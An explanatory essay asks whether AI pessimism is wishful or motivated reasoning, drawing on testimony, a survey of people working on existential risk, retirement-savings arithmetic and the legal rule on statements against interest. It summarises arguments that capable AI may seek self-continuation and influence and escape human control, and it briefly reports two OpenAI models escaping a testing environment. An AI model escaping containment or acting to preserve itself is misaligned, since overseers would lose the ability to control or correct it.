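# Is AI pessimism too costly to be wishful thinking?

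## What are AI pessimists accused of, and how do they answer?

AI pessimism is the view that advanced artificial intelligence is likely, or far too likely, to cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People who hold it, popularly called "doomers", differ over the odds. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger, put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are far more pessimistic. They argue in their 2025 book that humans will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build (AI Frontiers, *Summary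 of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025).

Their reasoning runs roughly like this. Companies are spending enormous sums to build systems that outperform people at most tasks. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that such a system will pursue the goals its makers intend, and almost any goal gives a capable system some reason to keep itself running and to gain influence. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a page he wrote around the middle of 2023, breaks the risk into four probabilities, all on the assumption that regulation stays as it is. *A* is the chance that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company could afford. *B* is the chance that someone then deliberately tells one to do something catastrophic, and *C* the chance that someone instructs one in a way that leaves it autonomous and dangerously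 misaligned. *D* is the chance that existing defenses protect us anyway. The risk is then about

*A* × (1 − (1 − *B*)(1 − *C*)) × (1 − *D*).

Someone who puts every one of these at one half gets 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5, or about 19%. So a person can be an AI pessimist without feeling sure of any single step. But all four numbers are judgment calls about events that have not happened, so pessimists can be suspected of bias. Seth Herd, who studied cognitive biases before turning to AI safety, argues in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* that bias has more influence where there is less direct evidence, as in forecasting the effects of AI.

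The bias in question is motivated reasoning, which means letting what one wants, fears or gains affect how one weighs evidence. *Most of my concerns about AI are probably irrelevant* (2026), a programmer's blog post, gives the example of a smoker who seizes on evidence that smoking reduces appetite. He reasons that quitting would make him put on weight, which is unhealthy, so he had better keep smoking. As Herd stresses, researchers use the term for a largely unconscious process, so accusing people of motivated reasoning does not mean accusing them of lying.

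Wishful thinking is motivated reasoning in which a person believes something because they want it to be true. For example, a couple planning an outdoor wedding read that there is a 40% chance of rain and become certain that the day will be dry. A smoker who believes that quitting would make him gain weight doesn't want that to be true, but he likes believing it because it gives him a reason to keep smoking. Much of the dispute over AI pessimism depends on this difference between wanting a claim to be true and benefiting from believing it.

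### The charge

AI pessimists are accused of motivated pessimism, meaning that they hold their view because of what it gives them, such as status, belonging, meaning or income. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and now runs the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, made a version of this accusation in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter to readers of his newsletter, The Batch, dated October 30, 2024. In his 2023 Halloween letter, he described seeking out people who feared extinction to learn how they thought it could happen, and he called the claims sensationalist. In 2024 he turned to why well-informed people would make them.

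Most of Ng's answer concerns incentives. He writes that companies that train large models have pushed governments to regulate their competitors heavily, including those who release models openly. Some entrepreneurs use the danger to excite investors, since a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. Fear is also an easy way to get attention, he argues, and it lets a company or a legislator play savior. It can also create a market for businesses that help others comply with new rules. On this last point, Ng cites what he regards as a conflict of interest involving a prominent backer of California's SB-1047. According to The Batch (2024), elsewhere in the same issue, the bill would have made developers of the largest models liable for unintended harms and required a "kill switch", but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

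These are mostly reasons to *say* that AI is dangerous, and a company could act on all of them even if none of its employees believed it. Ng comes closer to describing motivated reasoning in a short passage about people he has watched. They began with mild warnings, received attention or praise, and were encouraged to "double down and become more alarmist over time." He suggests that the wish to stay consistent with their earlier statements then kept them moving in the same direction. This mechanism is plausible and requires no plan or dishonesty, but the passage is weak evidence for it, because Ng names nobody and doesn't indicate how many people he has in mind or how many became less alarmist.

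Ng concedes that "the motivations that underlie any specific person's actions are hard to guess," says that arguments about substance carry the most weight, and discloses that he favors the AI community and open source. Ng (2026) returned to the subject in March 2026 in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, where he says that he respects the intellectual honesty of anyone sincerely worried about extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He still counts people seeking attention or profit, and companies seeking rules that favor them, among those who spread alarm.

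An earlier and much ruder version comes from Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist. He gave a talk in Zagreb on October 29, 2016, subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People", and published the text on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016). His target was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name. Much of the talk is about AI itself. Cegłowski argues that intelligence is too poorly defined for anyone to say that a machine could maximize it, and that a great deal of it may not give much control over others. Stephen Hawking, for example, could not talk a cat into a cat carrier. Cegłowski then turns to what he calls the outside view, which means judging an argument by the people making it instead of by its content. He imagines visitors in funny robes who come to your door with an airtight case that a UFO is on its way. You may be unable to refute them, but you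 would still conclude from all your experience that you are dealing with a cult.

He says that worry about superintelligence, seen from outside, is a religion in which "even committed atheists can rationalize their way into the comforts of faith." It has a god, which the believers get to build, an urgent need for money, and, by his count, four separate routes to immortality. It also gives believers a heroic role, since a few clever people must save the universe. They earn more esteem for more outlandish ideas, which show that they have the courage to follow an argument to its conclusion.

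The rewards Ng describes come largely from outsiders (journalists, investors and lawmakers), while those in Cegłowski's Zagreb talk come from fellow believers and the believer's own sense of purpose. Some of Cegłowski's rewards fit AI pessimists badly. Believers can hope for eternal life only if the machine turns out benevolent, so someone who expects extinction gets the urgency and heroism without much prospect of eternal life. Part of the talk has also dated. Cegłowski called AI risk "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology," but in July 2026 two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a closed-off testing environment, an incident Lichtenberg recounts. The psychological half has lasted better, or at least still finds readers. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) passed it on in June of that year.

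A cruder accusation is that pessimists only pretend to expect catastrophe. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the company and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives." He wrote that this was no marketing stunt. A column in The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, raised the possibility that it was one, meant to make Anthropic's software look powerful and to bring in regulation that would hurt competitors. The columnist cites how quickly advocacy groups shared the post and who funds those groups, but this does not show that Coxon gained anything. In any case, the charge of motivated pessimism applies only to people who mean what they say, because someone who is pretending has no belief for a motive to explain.

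### The reply

Many AI pessimists answer that they would much rather be wrong. Bengio writes in his FAQ that he wanted to clarify the arguments first of all for himself, because he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry." He also addresses whether talk of superhuman AI is hype that serves a clique of experts and a few companies, answering that such AI could still be decades away and that he hopes it is. On their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write in *What are your incentives and conflicts of interest, as authors?* that they would be "ecstatic" to conclude that civilization is not in danger, and that they would love to retire or make more money elsewhere.

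Remarks like these are not yet an argument, and Bengio was explaining why he wrote the page, not defending his good faith. Spelled out, the argument they suggest is the costly-belief reply:

1. People tend to believe what suits them.
2. Believing that AI is likely to end in catastrophe brings anxiety, social cost and sacrifice.
3. So the belief does not suit the people who hold it.
4. So motive is an unlikely explanation of why they hold it.
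5. So the belief deserves more trust than it would otherwise get.

The first step is that people drift toward beliefs that suit them. Ng and Cegłowski need something like it too, because otherwise the rewards they list wouldn't explain why people are pessimistic about AI. Pessimists accept this step and reply that a belief that makes its holders miserable must have arisen some other way. Nearly every belief has some drawbacks, so step 3 has to be about whether the drawbacks of pessimism outweigh its benefits to the pessimist, counting feelings, standing, money and meaning.

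Step 4 only clears the pessimist of one suspicion. Step 5 is a claim in the pessimist's favor, and people who give the reply often leave it unsaid. Soares and Yudkowsky don't make that claim. They admit that donors who share their concerns fund MIRI, which pays their salaries, and that the book may bring in more donations. Then they argue that none of this settles anything. A reader who goes by motives can find a reason to dismiss every source, including academics, companies and nonprofits, and his beliefs will then depend on whom he chose to dismiss. Ng, on the other side of the debate, says much the same. But step 5 is the one that matters to most people, because they cannot check the technical arguments themselves and have to go partly by who is speaking and why.

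### Three kinds of cost

The reply depends on what a pessimist means by "costly." In the emotional version, the belief brings fear, or grief over a future the pessimist no longer expects to see. Bengio's remark illustrates this version, which is the most direct response to Cegłowski's claim that the belief is a comfort.

The social version is about ridicule and lost standing. Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that humans "have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist." Cegłowski's talk, which warns against turning into "an AI weenie," is a fair example of the ridicule alarmists could expect. Lichtenberg writes that for years the claim that AI could cause extinction was mostly outside "acceptable, career-safe political speech," but he thinks this changed in 2026. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days,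 and Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell." So the strength of the social version may depend on when someone came to believe the claim.

The material version concerns money and careers, and answers Ng's talk of business advantage. Soares and Yudkowsky report that they spent their whole advance on publicity for the book and that the royalties go to MIRI to repay its staff's time. They add that their contract would eventually give them a share of the profits if the book did extraordinarily well. Coxon's sacrifice is harder to estimate. The Daily Wire mentions reports that his Anthropic stock will not vest, but notes that outsiders don't know what he holds in either company.

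A pessimist may face only some of these drawbacks. A researcher at a safety nonprofit whose colleagues agree with her may suffer little besides fear, while an employee who resigns publicly can lose a fortune but become famous.

### Where the objections fall

One objection to step 1 is that people may not reliably avoid beliefs that frighten them, since threats also grab attention. If so, the reply loses its starting point, but the accusation loses some of its support too. An objection to step 2 is that the costs are smaller than pessimists claim, or fall on only a few of them. This has to be checked person by person, because Bengio, who came to the worry late in a distinguished career, is in a different position from a student who picked it up alongside most of his friends.

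A critic can object to step 3 that the reply leaves out what pessimists gain from their belief. A close group may give them enough belonging and esteem to make up for whatever outsiders take away, which is how Cegłowski's ladder is supposed to work.

Step 4 faces two objections that would hold even if the belief really did leave people worse off overall. First, motives can produce unwelcome beliefs. The philosopher Alfred Mele uses the term "twisted self-deception" for a motivated belief in something the believer wants to be false. Second, people who have already made sacrifices for a belief may hold it more firmly because of them.

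The objection to step 5 is that someone with no motive for a belief can still misread the evidence or trust the wrong people.

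## What does AI pessimism cost its holders, and what does it bring them?

According to the costly-belief reply, pessimism hurts the people who hold it more than it helps them. Most of the evidence for this is what pessimists say about themselves. That evidence is weak when they are answering an accusation, because they have reason to mention the sleepless nights and leave out the pleasures. Some of the more useful testimony comes from people who mentioned both when they weren't defending themselves, such as while comparing notes with a colleague.

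### Fear, grief and fun

In late 2023 two AI pessimists published a conversation about the psychology of AI risk. Joep Meindertsma founded the campaign group PauseAI, and Igor Ivanov is a psychotherapist whose clients include people working on AI safety. Meindertsma had thought about the dangers of AI for about seven years, but he became scared only shortly before the conversation, after he saw OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and began to picture how things could go wrong in his own life. For about two months he cried every few days. He compares it to the grief of someone who has learned that they have a fatal disease.

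Meindertsma's two months of crying support the reply, but his seven calm years matter too. He suspects that people who can play with frightening hypotheticals without feeling bad are the most likely to conclude that AI is dangerous, and that the same ability then keeps them from taking the conclusion to heart. If he is right, pessimism itself causes little distress for many of the people who hold it, and the pain comes from imagining the catastrophe vividly. His account also fits another explanation, that GPT-4 changed what he believed by making the danger look much closer. In that case the belief did cause his grief, but he had not fully held it until then.

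Ivanov became interested in June 2022, after a Google employee said that the company's LaMDA language model was conscious. He had panic attacks. He asked the technical people he knew whether there was anything to worry about, and most told him there wasn't, but he found their arguments weak. If he remembers this correctly, he was looking for a reason to give up the belief and didn't find one, which is not usual in wishful thinking.

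Yet by the time of the conversation, Ivanov called his work on AI safety "a lot of fun." He liked the competition and the constant pressure to learn, and said he wouldn't swap the work for any other job. Meindertsma envied him. He found his ordinary work, building databases and writing code, far more enjoyable than anything he did about AI, and said he sometimes had to hide from the truth to function. Both men had been through a bad time over the same belief, so the belief alone can't explain why one ended up enjoying himself. The difference seems to come from how they regarded the work, and perhaps from temperament.

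Temperament also makes it harder to tell how much unhappiness AI pessimism causes. Ivanov describes himself as a somewhat anxious person and thinks this contributes to his urge to act. He also finds it plausible that depression and AI pessimism reinforce each other, because people who expect to die soon become depressed, and depressed people more readily believe that everyone will die. He warns that his clients are a small and biased sample. But if he is even partly right, some pessimists would have been unhappy anyway, and we shouldn't attribute all of their unhappiness to the belief.

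### Losing the right to a hot cocoa

Anna Salamon worked at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. Over twelve years, she talked with a few hundred people who were coming to take seriously the idea that AI might radically transform the world. In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (2020), she guesses that this change is often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion.

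She compares people who come to think that AI may soon end or remake everything to people who have just stopped believing in God. A religious person may believe, partly because of God, that it is worth getting out of bed and fine to care about one's friends. Most atheists believe these things too, but someone who has just lost their faith may be unsure of them for a while, until they work out new reasons. People who come to this view of AI go through something similar with rest, hobbies and friendship. They wonder whether they may still buy a hot cocoa, now that the money could do something important. They go to the beach with friends and can't enjoy it. Some lose interest in their day job or their partner's work, and some start to wonder whether honesty still matters when so much is at stake.

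Salamon also met many people who said the risk was "only abstract" to them but then burst into tears or showed some other strong emotion when asked certain questions. This is evidence against the idea that pessimists are emotionally detached from the risk, since they may be more upset than they realize.

These are one person's impressions, and she met many of these people because they sought out workshops like hers. It is also unclear whether pessimism is what disrupted them, since the scenarios she has in mind include wonderful futures as well as fatal ones. The cocoa dilemma comes from thinking that the stakes are enormous and that one's own money or time could affect the outcome. Someone who thought AI would probably go well, but that a donation could slightly improve the odds, would face the same question at the café. Much of what Salamon describes is therefore a cost of feeling responsible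 for the future, which AI pessimists often do and optimists sometimes do.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who replied to Salamon's post, thinks the experience is more like finding a faith than losing one. Someone might give up cocoa because they had started believing in God, but it would be odd to do so because they had stopped. He adds that worry about AI is not a religion. Still, converts do not usually see the demands of their new faith as pure loss, which is a reason to be careful about counting every sacrifice as suffering.

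Kaj Sotala's reply shows how hard it is to work out how AI pessimism affects even one person. He recognized most of the disruptions on Salamon's list, but traced them to feelings of guilt and worthlessness that he had also had in other contexts. When suicidal friends leaned on him for help, for example, he had also asked himself what right he had to rest. He suspects that ideas about AI would have disturbed him less without those feelings.

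Ben Pace says that the overall effect on his happiness and relationships was strongly positive, though he had a bad time at university. He would only spend time with people who cared about catastrophic risks, and for about six months he opened every meeting with a list of 10 to 15 possible topics to be ranked by usefulness, which put many people off. When he told his family that the world might end and that he should do something about it, they thought it sounded mad and ignored it. But he also made the closest friendships of his life, and he stopped worrying about his grades once he saw that he could find work through people he knew in the movement. Pace credits a whole package of ideas about reasoning and ambition, of which concern about extinction was only one part, so his case doesn't show what pessimism alone did for him.

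### How common is the strain?

The best available numbers come from a small survey by the team of Spencer Greenberg, founder of ClearerThinking.org. He described it on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on the world's most pressing problems. The survey covered people who work on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. Most were between 25 and 45 and had been in their field for less than ten years.

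Very few respondents appeared to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder, but most found the work psychologically hard. The median respondent picked six difficulties from a list. 52% said these difficulties hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The most common complaint was trouble switching off after work (68%), followed by imposter syndrome, meaning a secret fear of not being good enough (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry about the work (54%). Fewer reported loneliness (32%), hopelessness or depression (29%) or fear of death (22%).

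The strain is real and common among the people who answered, but it is unclear how much of it comes from expecting a catastrophe. Ambitious young people in almost any competitive profession would probably report trouble switching off, imposter syndrome and burnout, and the survey had no comparison group, such as junior academics. Hopelessness and fear of death, the complaints that sound most like the result of expecting everyone to die, are among the least common. The sample also includes people who worry about farm animals and may have no strong view about AI, and it leaves out pessimists in unrelated jobs, such as accounting. People who were struggling may have been more likely to answer, though those who struggled most may already have left. The figures are therefore not a reliable measure of how much strain AI pessimism causes.

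The podcast is more informative about what pessimism brings its holders. Its host, Luisa Rodriguez, says she felt a "high" when she first became convinced that risks to human survival were real. She had learned something important that few others took seriously, she had a chance to do work that mattered, and the ideas were interesting, like good science fiction. She feels awkward about this, but therapists who treat people in the field told her it is common. Greenberg isn't surprised. He says special knowledge about the fate of the world is "an incredibly attractive idea," and that it can also give people meaning and a community.

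Cegłowski said something similar to mock believers, but Rodriguez and Greenberg share many of the worries. Neither gains anything by admitting it, which is a reason to believe them. Rodriguez says the high tends to come first and a "chronic, low-grade emergency state" comes later. A person could be drawn to the belief by how it feels in the first few weeks and then suffer for years. The belief could therefore be partly motivated even if it does the person more harm than good over a lifetime. Ivanov, though, had the panic attacks first and the fun afterwards.

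Rodriguez also says she had always told herself she wanted to work harder only to do more good, but on reflection, part of her wants people to admire her for it. Greenberg thinks people in a community that prizes effort can end up competing over who can exhaust themselves the most. If so, exhaustion can win people respect even as it harms their health.

### Who thinks you are a lunatic?

Meindertsma said in 2023 that since he began working on AI safety, more people than ever thought he was a lunatic. Ivanov said that he enjoyed being part of a group of very smart people working on what may be the most important problem in the world. "My ego likes this," he admitted. The same person may experience both, losing the respect of his neighbors but gaining that of people whose opinion he has come to value more.

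A pessimist can also keep quiet. Ivanov thought superhuman AI might be only two years away, but he was strongly tempted to tell strangers that AI might become a threat in ten, so as not to sound crazy. Meindertsma thought this kind of self-censorship was common, and that organizations lobbying governments were publicly asking for much less than their staff privately wanted. Keeping quiet may be lonely, but people are ridiculed mostly for announcing the belief, so they can choose how much ridicule to risk.

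AI pessimism probably harms its holders less now than it did then. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports an Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research poll of 2,140 American adults, conducted from September 24 to 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Sixty-four percent said that AI in the US was developing too quickly, and only 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too quickly. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press report on the same poll, says the risk of AI escaping human control and harming people was once the stuff of science fiction but is now a more pressing concern. It adds that even leaders of companies building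 the most advanced models are calling for a slowdown.

A person who tells colleagues that AI is moving too fast is therefore agreeing with most of the country, and it is hard to see how saying so could hurt them socially. But the poll had no question about extinction, so a worried respondent need not be an AI pessimist in the sense used here. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota whom Fortune quotes, is mainly worried that self-driving trucks will take his job. He mentions the film *Terminator* as something people can relate to, but says he doesn't know how it will all turn out. Someone who says that we will probably all be dead in ten years is making a much stronger claim, and the poll doesn't show how Theusch would react to it.

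Public attention to the stronger claim has also gone up and down. In August 2025, Wong's Atlantic article *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) described people in the industry who warn of an apocalypse as more panicked and "harder to dismiss." In March 2026, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) treated the subject as a fashion that had passed, saying people had begun using AI for work and children's parties and stopped talking about the end of the world. Attention rose again in the second half of 2026. According to WNYC's page for the New Yorker Radio Hour episode *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash*, people discussed fears of job loss, economic collapse and even human extinction "constantly" during the year.

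A prominent pessimist could still expect mockery in October. In the Futurism article *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement*, Wilkins (2026) calls Nate Soares of MIRI a "prolific doom-monger" and his warnings a "schtick." Wilkins also complains that these warnings have brought Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky high-profile media appearances, book deals and direct access to politicians. He is right that they have gained a lot of attention. Yascha Mounk, interviewing Soares for his podcast, noted that their book was already on the New York Times bestseller list. But hardly any pessimists write bestsellers, and a student who tells her parents that she may not live to forty is ridiculed without getting any media attention.

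### Why a missing pension is not much of a sacrifice

Soares was in the news that week for saying on a podcast from The Atlantic, "I do not save for retirement right now." He added that he had a 401(k) from his time at Google but had not contributed for a decade. Wilkins reports that Soares thinks there is a more than 50% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within the next ten years, though he doesn't think it inevitable and says he is doing everything he can to stop it.

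The statement that he doesn't save for retirement is better evidence than the detail about his 401(k). A 401(k) is an American retirement account offered through an employer, and people who leave a company normally can't keep paying into its plan, so the decade without contributions partly reflects a change of job.

It is evidence mainly of sincerity. Someone who is certain to die before retirement loses nothing by not saving for it, and he can spend the money now. Soares isn't certain, so he does give something up, and a rough calculation shows how much. Suppose a person thirty years from retirement invests $10,000 at 5% a year after inflation. If she lives to collect it, she will have

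$10,000 × 1.05³⁰ ≈ $43,200.

If *p* is the chance that a catastrophe comes first, her expected payout is (1 − *p*) × $43,200. At *p* = 50%, that is about $21,600, more than double what she put in. At 90%, it is about $4,300, less than half of what she put in. Her expected payout falls below what she put in when *p* is above about 77%.

So a 50% chance of extinction makes saving much less attractive but not pointless. Soares's estimate is "over" 50% and covers only ten years, so his figure for thirty years should be higher still. He may well be above the break-even point. In that case, not saving makes sense given his forecast and will hurt him only if the forecast is wrong.

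His decision is therefore some evidence of what he believes. Someone who privately thought AI would turn out fine would be risking poverty in old age just to exaggerate for effect in an interview. It would be easier to keep saving and claim otherwise, which outsiders can't check. But if we take the remark at face value, it shows that Soares isn't pretending. It is much weaker evidence that pessimism has made his life worse, because in his own view he has lost little and has had the use of the money.

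Other people who take the danger seriously draw the opposite conclusion about their savings. In *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, posted on the online forum LessWrong on November 18, 2026, Annapurna (2026) asked whether others had stopped saving or begun working less now that superhuman AI seemed closer. Neither of the two people who replied had. One, Ustice, was trying to be more careful with money to get through a strange period. He argued that someone who sees an 80% chance of being dead in two years still needs a plan for the other 20%, because they would then have their whole life ahead of them. The other, StanislavKrym, argued that if AI threatens to create a permanent underclass, people have a reason to stay out of it rather than to cut their savings. Two replies are too few to show what LessWrong users in general do, and neither writer gave his own odds of catastrophe.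 But the exchange shows that a person can worry a good deal about AI and still save.

### Equity and salaries

Daniel Kokotajlo is a better example of financial sacrifice. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he was ready to forfeit his equity to remain free to criticize the company. Unlike a pension, that money would have been useful to him in the years he expected to have left, so giving it up would have been a real loss even by his own forecast. His readiness to accept that loss is evidence of his sincerity, whether or not he ended up poorer.

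But Kokotajlo's belief didn't require him to give up his equity. A colleague who agreed with him about everything could have kept both the equity and the forecast by staying quiet. Kokotajlo gave up the equity to speak freely, and speaking freely has also brought him an audience. In November 2026 he discussed the future of AI with the researcher Ege Erdil on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, writes that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Kokotajlo could hardly have counted on becoming well known, so it would be unfair to infer that he gave up money for that reason. Still, an account of what pessimism has done for him should include the audience.

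Salary seems the most obvious gain, and critics often bring it up. MIRI pays Soares and Yudkowsky, but they say they could earn more elsewhere. If so, their salaries are no reason to suspect them, because a job is a financial gain only if it pays more than the person could earn in another one. The claim is plausible for Soares, who used to work at Google, but harder to assess for Yudkowsky, who has spent most of his working life on this subject.

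A salary can matter more to keeping a belief than to adopting one. A programmer who takes a pay cut to work on AI risk is not doing it for the money. But if he began to doubt ten years later that AI was dangerous, he would have to think about giving up his job, his colleagues and any reputation he had built, and returning to an industry that had moved on. The pay cut is therefore good evidence about why he started, but poor evidence about why he still believes AI is dangerous.

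The largest sums are probably at AI companies rather than nonprofits. WNYC notes that Anthropic was a small startup three years ago and, after selling shares to the public in 2026, is one of the largest companies in the world. Somebody who joined it early because they were frightened of AI, and who received stock, may now be rich. This gain comes from a job, and it could push that person's beliefs in either direction, because they have a reason to think that AI is dangerous enough to need safety researchers and a reason to think that their employer can handle it.

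### The account so far

The table below sets out the main cases. Very few of the effects listed come from the belief itself. Someone who privately expects a catastrophe, tells no one and changes nothing may only have some bad nights and perhaps the early thrill that Rodriguez describes. Most of the larger drawbacks, and most of the gains, come from acting on the belief or announcing it. Whether pessimism leaves a person worse off overall will therefore differ a great deal between a campaigner and a silent believer.

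| Case | Cost or gain? | Where it mainly comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Meindertsma's two months of crying; Ivanov's panic attacks | Cost | The belief itself, once it felt real |
| Trouble enjoying rest, friends and hobbies (Salamon) | Cost | The belief, combined with a sense of personal responsibility |
| Trouble switching off, imposter syndrome, burnout (80,000 Hours) | Cost | Acting on it, by working in the field |
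| Rodriguez's early "high" (80,000 Hours) | Gain | The belief itself, and the prospect of acting on it |
| Ivanov's enjoyment of his work; Pace's friendships and career | Gain | Acting on it |
| Strangers, relatives or journalists thinking one mad | Cost | Announcing it |
| Soares and Yudkowsky's bestseller, interviews and political access | Gain | Announcing it |
| Soares's missing retirement savings | Small cost by his own forecast, large if he is wrong; more to spend now | Acting on it |
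| Kokotajlo's readiness to forfeit equity | Cost he was willing to bear | Keeping the freedom to announce it |
| Salaries at MIRI | Gain only if they exceed what staff could earn elsewhere | Acting on it |

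## What can the cost of a belief prove?

Suppose an AI pessimist has lost sleep, friends and money over her belief. Her losses might show that she is sincere, that no motive produced the belief, or even that the belief is true. These conclusions are separate, because a sincere person may have talked herself into her belief, and a person with no motive can still be wrong. The costly-belief reply is about motive, but her losses most directly show that she is sincere.

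### Statements against interest

English courts were already accepting statements against the speaker's own interest as evidence by 1808. A court normally refuses to hear hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom that one side offers as proof of what it asserts, because the speaker may have been lying and nobody can cross-examine him. But *Rule 804* of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets American federal courts hear a statement against the speaker's own interest if the speaker has died or can't testify for some other reason. Suppose a shopkeeper wrote in his diary that he owed his brother $5,000, and then died. The court can hear about the diary because a reasonable person in his position would have written that "only if the person believed it to be true." The drafting committee wrote in its notes that people do not make statements that damage them "unless satisfied for good reason that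 they are true."

This supports the reply well, and Daniel Kokotajlo's readiness to forfeit his OpenAI equity fits the rule well. The words "for good reason" also suggest more than sincerity. Someone about to lose a fortune over a claim has a reason to check it first, so a large cost is also weak evidence that the person was careful.

The rule covers only some kinds of harm to the speaker, though. The drafters also wanted to admit statements that would expose the speaker to "hatred, ridicule, or disgrace," because they thought these motivate people as strongly as money does. The House Judiciary Committee removed this provision as "lacking sufficient guarantees of reliability." Its Senate counterpart accepted the change, although it noted that there was considerable support for admitting such statements and that three states would do so. One problem with relying on ridicule as a guarantee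 is that it depends on the audience. A remark that disgraces a man at his office may win him admiration at his club, whereas a $5,000 debt is a loss in either place. So the law gives clearer support to a pessimist who has given up money than to one who has put up with mockery.

In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how far a damaging admission supports the truth of the statements made with it. A deputy sheriff had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in Reginald Harris's rental car. Harris admitted to a federal agent that he was transporting the cocaine, but said it belonged to Fredel Williamson. He later refused to testify, so the trial court let the agent repeat what he had said, and Williamson was convicted. The Supreme Court sent the case back. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that even people who are "not especially honest" tend not to incriminate themselves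 falsely, but that this doesn't make the rest of a confession more credible. She noted that mixing falsehood with damaging truth is one of the most effective ways to lie. Harris had made up parts of his first story.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for four justices, went further and argued that Harris's confession may have helped him on the whole, even though it seemed to hurt him. The police had caught him in the act, so he lost little by admitting his part, and he could hope for a shorter sentence if he made Williamson look like the more important criminal.

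Both opinions are relevant to people who leave AI companies. Kokotajlo risked his equity so that he could criticize OpenAI, and he would have run the same risk if he had expected superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2027. That he was ready to lose the money is therefore good evidence that he meant his criticisms, but less direct evidence about his forecasts. Ginsburg's point is that we can't tell how much a speaker loses by making a statement until we also ask what they stood to gain by it.

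A damaging statement is also not always enough by itself. Under the rule's current text, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, a party who offers someone's confession in a criminal case must also point to circumstances that clearly indicate it is trustworthy. Since December 2024, the court must also weigh any other evidence that supports or undermines the confession.

### Would anyone die for a lie?

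The shopkeeper knew whether he owed his brother money, so it is easy to infer from his believing in the debt that the debt was real. The Williamson opinion lists several ways a report like his can go wrong: the speaker may be lying, may have misperceived what happened, may remember it badly, or may be misunderstood by his listener. The harm a statement does to the speaker mainly reduces the danger that he is lying.

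A familiar argument for Christianity raises the same problem. It holds that most of the apostles died for saying that Jesus had risen from the dead, and that nobody would die for something they knew was a lie. McDowell (2016) defends a version of this argument in *Would Jesus' Disciples Have Died for a Lie?* He writes that it shows the apostles "were not liars," but he doesn't think it proves the resurrection. Patheos' *Who Would Die for a Lie?* (2015) criticizes the argument and mentions the September 11 hijackers and the Heaven's Gate cult, who also died for what they believed, though the beliefs of all three groups can't be true together.

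Defenders reply that the hijackers had no way of knowing whether they would reach paradise, but the apostles said they had seen the risen Jesus themselves, so they were in a position to know whether the story was true. Patheos questions how anyone knows how the apostles died. Still, a sacrifice is much better evidence that a belief is true when the believer was able to check it.

A researcher at an AI company can see what its models do in tests and whether her managers ignore warnings. If she gives up her stock to report what she saw, her sacrifice is decent evidence that it happened. But nobody can observe in advance whether AI will cause human extinction, so if she adds that there is a 70% chance everyone will die, her sacrifice shows only that she believes it. Her knowledge of AI may well make her a better judge of the danger than most of us, but she would know just as much if she had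 kept the stock.

Many critics of AI pessimism don't deny that pessimists are sincere. Christianity Today's *On Moving with Times* has a passage addressed to priests whose opinions have moved beyond the limits of their church's doctrine but who carry on as ministers. They are willing to lose promotions for their opinions, and so they "come to feel like martyrs." These priests misunderstand the complaint, because the laity never doubted their honesty about what they thought and were scandalized that they stayed in the job. An AI pessimist who answers Cegłowski by describing her sleepless nights is making a similar mistake, since his comparison with religion already assumes she is sincere. Her losses are much better evidence against the suggestion that the whole thing is a marketing stunt. To see whether they also count against motivated reasoning, we need some idea of what people do when a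 motivated belief brings them losses.

### When error gets expensive

In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that people enjoy some beliefs more than others, and that they indulge in comforting errors less when the cost rises, as they do with anything else they like. He calls this "rational irrationality." People are relaxed about questions where a mistake would do them no harm, and become more careful when they notice that it would do them a lot. They can do this without first working out the truth and then rejecting it. Caplan's students get angry when he links excessive wages to unemployment, but they don't ask for a million dollars a year when they apply for jobs. A man who is sure that poverty in poor countries will get worse tends to become less sure when somebody offers him a bet.

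The best theoretical argument that AI pessimism isn't wishful thinking is that if it were an indulgence, we would expect people to drop or soften it as they lost more by holding it. Some people have lost a lot by holding the belief and still hold it, so it probably isn't an indulgence for them.

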